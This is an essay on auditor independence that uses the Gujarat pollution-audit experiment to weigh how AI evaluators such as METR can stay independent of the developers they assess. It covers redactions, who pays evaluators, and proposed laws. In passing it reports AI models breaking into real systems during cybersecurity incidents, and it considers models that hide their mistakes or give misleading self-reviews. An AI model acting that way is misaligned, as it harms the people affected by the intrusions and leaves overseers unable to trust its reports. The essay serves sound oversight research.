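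#### How auditors reported when the plant paid

Near the end of the test, independent engineers repeated the auditors' readings at a sample of plants. Under the old system, auditors had reported airborne particles at 75% to 100% of the legal limit for 73% of plants, but the engineers found only 19% of plants in that range. They found 59% above the limit, compared with 7% in the audits.

Some auditors probably measured nothing. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than documenting how clean a plant was.

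Gujarat already had rules against false audits. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants still chose their own auditors, so being known as lenient helped an auditor get work.

#### What the reform changed

| Part | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
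| Assignment | The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | The regulator did little checking | Engineers repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Accuracy pay, second year only | None | 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest |

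Random assignment, adequate fees and re-checks support one another. Random assignment stops a plant from dismissing a strict auditor, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring still has a reason to invent readings. A generous fee doesn't stop a plant from paying the auditor a bribe. Re-checks make a bribe riskier to accept, but if plants could choose their auditors, lenient ones would still win more work.

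#### Effects on reports and on pollution

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the reform. Some false reporting remained, since auditors placed 39% of plants under the reform just below the particle limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants in the reform than at plants that had hired them directly. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing auditors' incentives, not from recruiting more honest auditors.

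About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extreme readings at plants outside the reform enlarged the average effect, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

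Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But every auditor in the reform became eligible for it at the same time, which left no group without the bonus for comparison within the reform.

### Auditing a risk without an agreed measure

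An engineer can check an emissions reading by measuring the same chimney again with the same instrument, but there is no comparable instrument for AI risk. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A second team's estimate of 1.4 would therefore not have shown that METR was dishonest.

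Re-checks deter lenient audits less when leniency is hard to prove. Suppose a lenient report protects $100,000 of an auditor's expected future work, and a second team re-checks 20% of reports. If a re-check always exposes leniency, a penalty above $500,000 ($100,000 ÷ 0.2) will deter it. If the second team can prove leniency only one time in four, the penalty must exceed $2 million, which a small audit firm might be unable to pay.

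Paying the first team for accuracy could even do harm. If the second team's opinion counts as the truth, the first team will earn the most by guessing that opinion, as employees do in Prendergast's model of yes-men.

A second team can easily repeat some parts of an AI audit, such as counting the attempts in a log or rerunning a simulated attack on a monitoring system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating criteria that evaluators can already verify from those that lack a reliable measure. It also recommends allowing a verdict of "insufficient evidence", so that a developer cannot get a better result by withholding files. Where auditors must rely on judgement, the second team could write its conclusion before reading the first team's, and the regulator could publish both.

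AI auditing may lack two other conditions that were present in Gujarat. The regulator there had enforcement power, and in the year before the study it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit of an AI developer may change nothing if nobody can act on it. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, whereas Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. If there were only three firms, random assignment would still prevent a developer from choosing its auditor, but all three might hope to work with the same few developers later.

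### Who invites, pays and edits AI auditors

In 2026, most outside evaluations of advanced AI happened because a developer volunteered for them or commissioned and paid for them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. A developer's main leverage over an unpaid evaluator is its control over the evaluator's access.

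Evaluators get the most access in an embedded assessment, working inside the company with much the same access as its employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies METR's test at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first. The second was the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, which METR carried out with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR's autumn assessment went further than either.

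| | March, Anthropic | July and August, OpenAI | August to October, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Systems that monitor the company's own AI agents | How the agents behaved during the break-in | How much AI speeds up the company's research |
| Evaluators' time | One person for three weeks | Six days on site | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Main limit | Covered only some of the monitoring systems | No queries to the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

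In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a voluntary promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access too, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff received company computers, a workspace and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

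#### The dispute over publication

Giving up a veto left open who controlled the text. Kalkar and colleagues note that tensions over publishing findings were threatening the independence of embedded evaluations soon after the September commitments. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

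Anthropic said its redactions aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called the redactions unfortunate, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". Readers can't tell whether a redacted passage would have helped a competitor or embarrassed Anthropic.

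METR's disclosure at least lets readers see how much they are taking on trust. Such statements can also be reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### Whether METR has softened its verdicts

If control over access silenced evaluators, METR's reviews of Anthropic should have been mild. They were not.

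- **May.** Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluators found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) also published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.
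- **October.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.
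- **November.** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The November work also showed that Anthropic's public and private reports differed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. Outsiders could not have compared the two versions without access to the private report.

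METR also kept its access after its criticism in May, and Anthropic gave it much more in August and October. This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that a harsh evaluator is never invited back.

The METR case is weaker evidence about evaluators in general. METR took no fee for its November assessment and its reputation depends on candor, so it had less to lose and more to gain from criticism than an auditor in Gujarat did. Anthropic had also publicly committed to embedded evaluators by October, so dropping METR, the best-known group, would have been embarrassing. A small firm that depends on one developer's contracts would have neither advantage.

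METR also accepted in October and November that the risk was low, so neither review shows what would happen if evaluators concluded that Anthropic must stop using a model. Such a finding would harm the company far more than criticism of its reasoning.

The public can judge only published reviews. Suppose ten evaluators review a developer and five of them are critical. If the developer vetoes three of the critical reviews, the public sees seven reviews, of which two (29%) are critical. Developers could announce each review when it begins, so that readers would know to ask about any that are missing.

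### The case for and against working inside the developer

The argument for embedding evaluators with a developer is that many of the most serious risks lie in how the developer uses its own models, which outsiders cannot examine by prompting a finished product. A single METR evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. An evaluator on the premises can also follow up on a surprising answer the same day and inspect sensitive systems without taking copies away.

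Preparing for outside scrutiny can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January.

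*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

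Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison supports having evaluators on site, but bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission.

Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that evaluators who share friends, training and ideas about risk with a developer's staff may overlook the same things. If embedding becomes the standard form of oversight, evaluators may learn to answer the questions that matter to developers and neglect harms to people who use AI at work or in public services. Giving evaluators full control of their reports would not correct this, because they would sincerely agree with the developers.

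The Gujarat results address only part of this dispute. Earlier researchers had suggested that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest when their pay and assignments stopped depending on the plants they audited. But most of them had been hiding violations they could measure, or not bothering to measure them. Better pay might do less for evaluators who sincerely share a developer's outlook.

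Embedded evaluators may also fail to catch a developer that sets out to deceive them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest can rule out major deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

On balance, the access is worth having, because without it there would be no outside evidence about most internal risks. It would be more useful if the developer could not withdraw it midway through an assessment. A contract or a law could fix the length of the assessment. It could also, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, require the developer to give reasons for refusing any request and let evaluators take serious concerns to the board and then to the government. A separate team that does not share an office with the developer could then review the embedded team's report.

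### When overseers rely on AI

Outside evaluators may depend on an AI system as well as on the company that makes it. The Hugging Face incident left so many records that the investigators at OpenAI had to delegate much of the analysis to what Charnock and colleagues call "often-unreliable AI agents".

People cannot replace AI reviewers when there are too many records to read. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million would need about 380 working years.

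The second scan found all four known cases and no others of similar or worse severity. Four cases are a weak test, because a scanner that misses 30% of such cases would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also knew about these cases before it began the wider search, so finding them again was probably easier than finding a new kind.

Reading a random sample by hand gives limited reassurance. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 9.2 million records that Claude had cleared and found no missed cases, there could still be about 9,200 in the full set. Planted cases, like the planted flaws in a red-team test, are more informative. If the scanner finds all 60 planted break-ins, it probably catches at least 95% of similar ones.

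Relying on a model also gives an auditor a motive to trust it. Suppose she has used a developer's model to sort the evidence and then finds signs that the model hides its mistakes. Reporting those signs would cast doubt on the rest of her report. She would be in a better position if she had used another developer's model and kept the original records, so that someone else could repeat the analysis.

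Another developer's model may share some of the same faults as the model it judges, but a model's review of itself is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review can point out gaps in an argument, but it is not independent evidence that Claude is safe, because a model with a hidden fault could write the same review.

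#### Governments that need the systems they judge

A government may come to depend on an AI system for tax collection, benefits or defence while one of its agencies judges that system. There is little direct evidence on how this affects verdicts, but dependence on a software supplier has already obstructed oversight. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company to answer requests for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which hampered later audits.

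Suppose a regulator finds a 1% chance that a flaw in a benefits system will cause $2 billion in damage this year, an expected loss of $20 million. The government will switch to another supplier if switching costs $5 million, but not if it costs $50 million.

Keeping the system may be the right choice, because people also suffer when they don't receive their benefits. But officials who know that the government cannot switch may start to describe a 1% risk as 0.1%, which distorts the evidence for that choice. A government can guard against this by having a separate body estimate the risk and publish the figure before anyone decides whether to keep the system. It can also pay for a second supplier or a working manual procedure. This spending looks wasteful until the regulator has to report a problem, but it makes the threat to suspend a system believable.

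### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The developer no longer pays its auditor directly | The auditor may still want access or a job |
| Random assignment | The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor | A small pool of auditors may share one outlook |
| Rotation | Long relationships end | The developer may choose the successor, who must learn the systems from scratch |
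| Cooling-off periods | An auditor cannot move straight to a job at the developer, or the reverse | Friendships remain, and fewer experts are available |
| Disclosure | Readers can discount a verdict from an auditor with ties to the developer | The ties themselves |
| Editorial control | The developer cannot remove criticism | The developer still decides what the auditor sees |

Pooled fees and random assignment have the strongest support, because both were part of the Gujarat reform. Credit rating agencies had neither before the 2008 financial crisis, so a bank that did not get the top rating for a package of loans could take it to another agency. Investors relied on the resulting ratings, many of which understated the risk of subprime mortgages.

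Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require AI companies to pay into a fund, whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat evaluations that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Funding is less secure when it depends on a company's goodwill. For example, Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on the company for any more.

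Rotation looks weaker on its own, since auditors in Gujarat falsified reports while a three-year limit was in force. It would also be burdensome in AI, where METR needed eleven weeks for a single assessment. Rotating individual team members, with some overlap, would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole organisation.

Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and evaluators in either direction. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should stand aside if they or their close family own shares in the developer, and should not sell it advice on fixing the faults they find. An auditor hoping for a lucrative consulting contract has much the same reason to be lenient as one hoping for another audit.

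To limit developers' editorial control, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and having evaluators state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. METR had the second protection in November. But if the redactions cover most of the best evidence, a second evaluator with full access should confirm that the published conclusion follows from that evidence.

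#### Which remedies are law

Very few of these remedies are legal requirements for AI. Illinois comes closest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large developers of advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developers. But the act requires each developer to "annually retain a third party", so the company apparently still chooses its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The law's effect will depend heavily on whether an auditor can count as "financially independent" while relying on fees from the companies it audits.

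California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, regulates the evaluators. An organisation can apply to a state agency for official designation and must show expertise, independence and documented methods. The act does not require any developer to hire a designated organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

The AI Evaluator Forum has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, and has also endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. Standards like AEF-1 can help an evaluator refuse bad terms, but a developer can still look for another evaluator who accepts those terms.

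Connecticut's small pilot scheme may put new pressure on evaluators. Companies that pass a voluntary evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, so a favourable verdict could be very valuable to them. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of these laws and bills mentions no pooled fund or random assignment.

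A state could make audits compulsory, as Illinois does, draw the auditors at random from a list like California's, and pay them from mandatory fees from every large developer. This would reproduce the assignment and payment parts of the Gujarat reform. The re-checks would take more work to reproduce, because a second team would need the same access as the first, and in 2026 only the developer could grant it.
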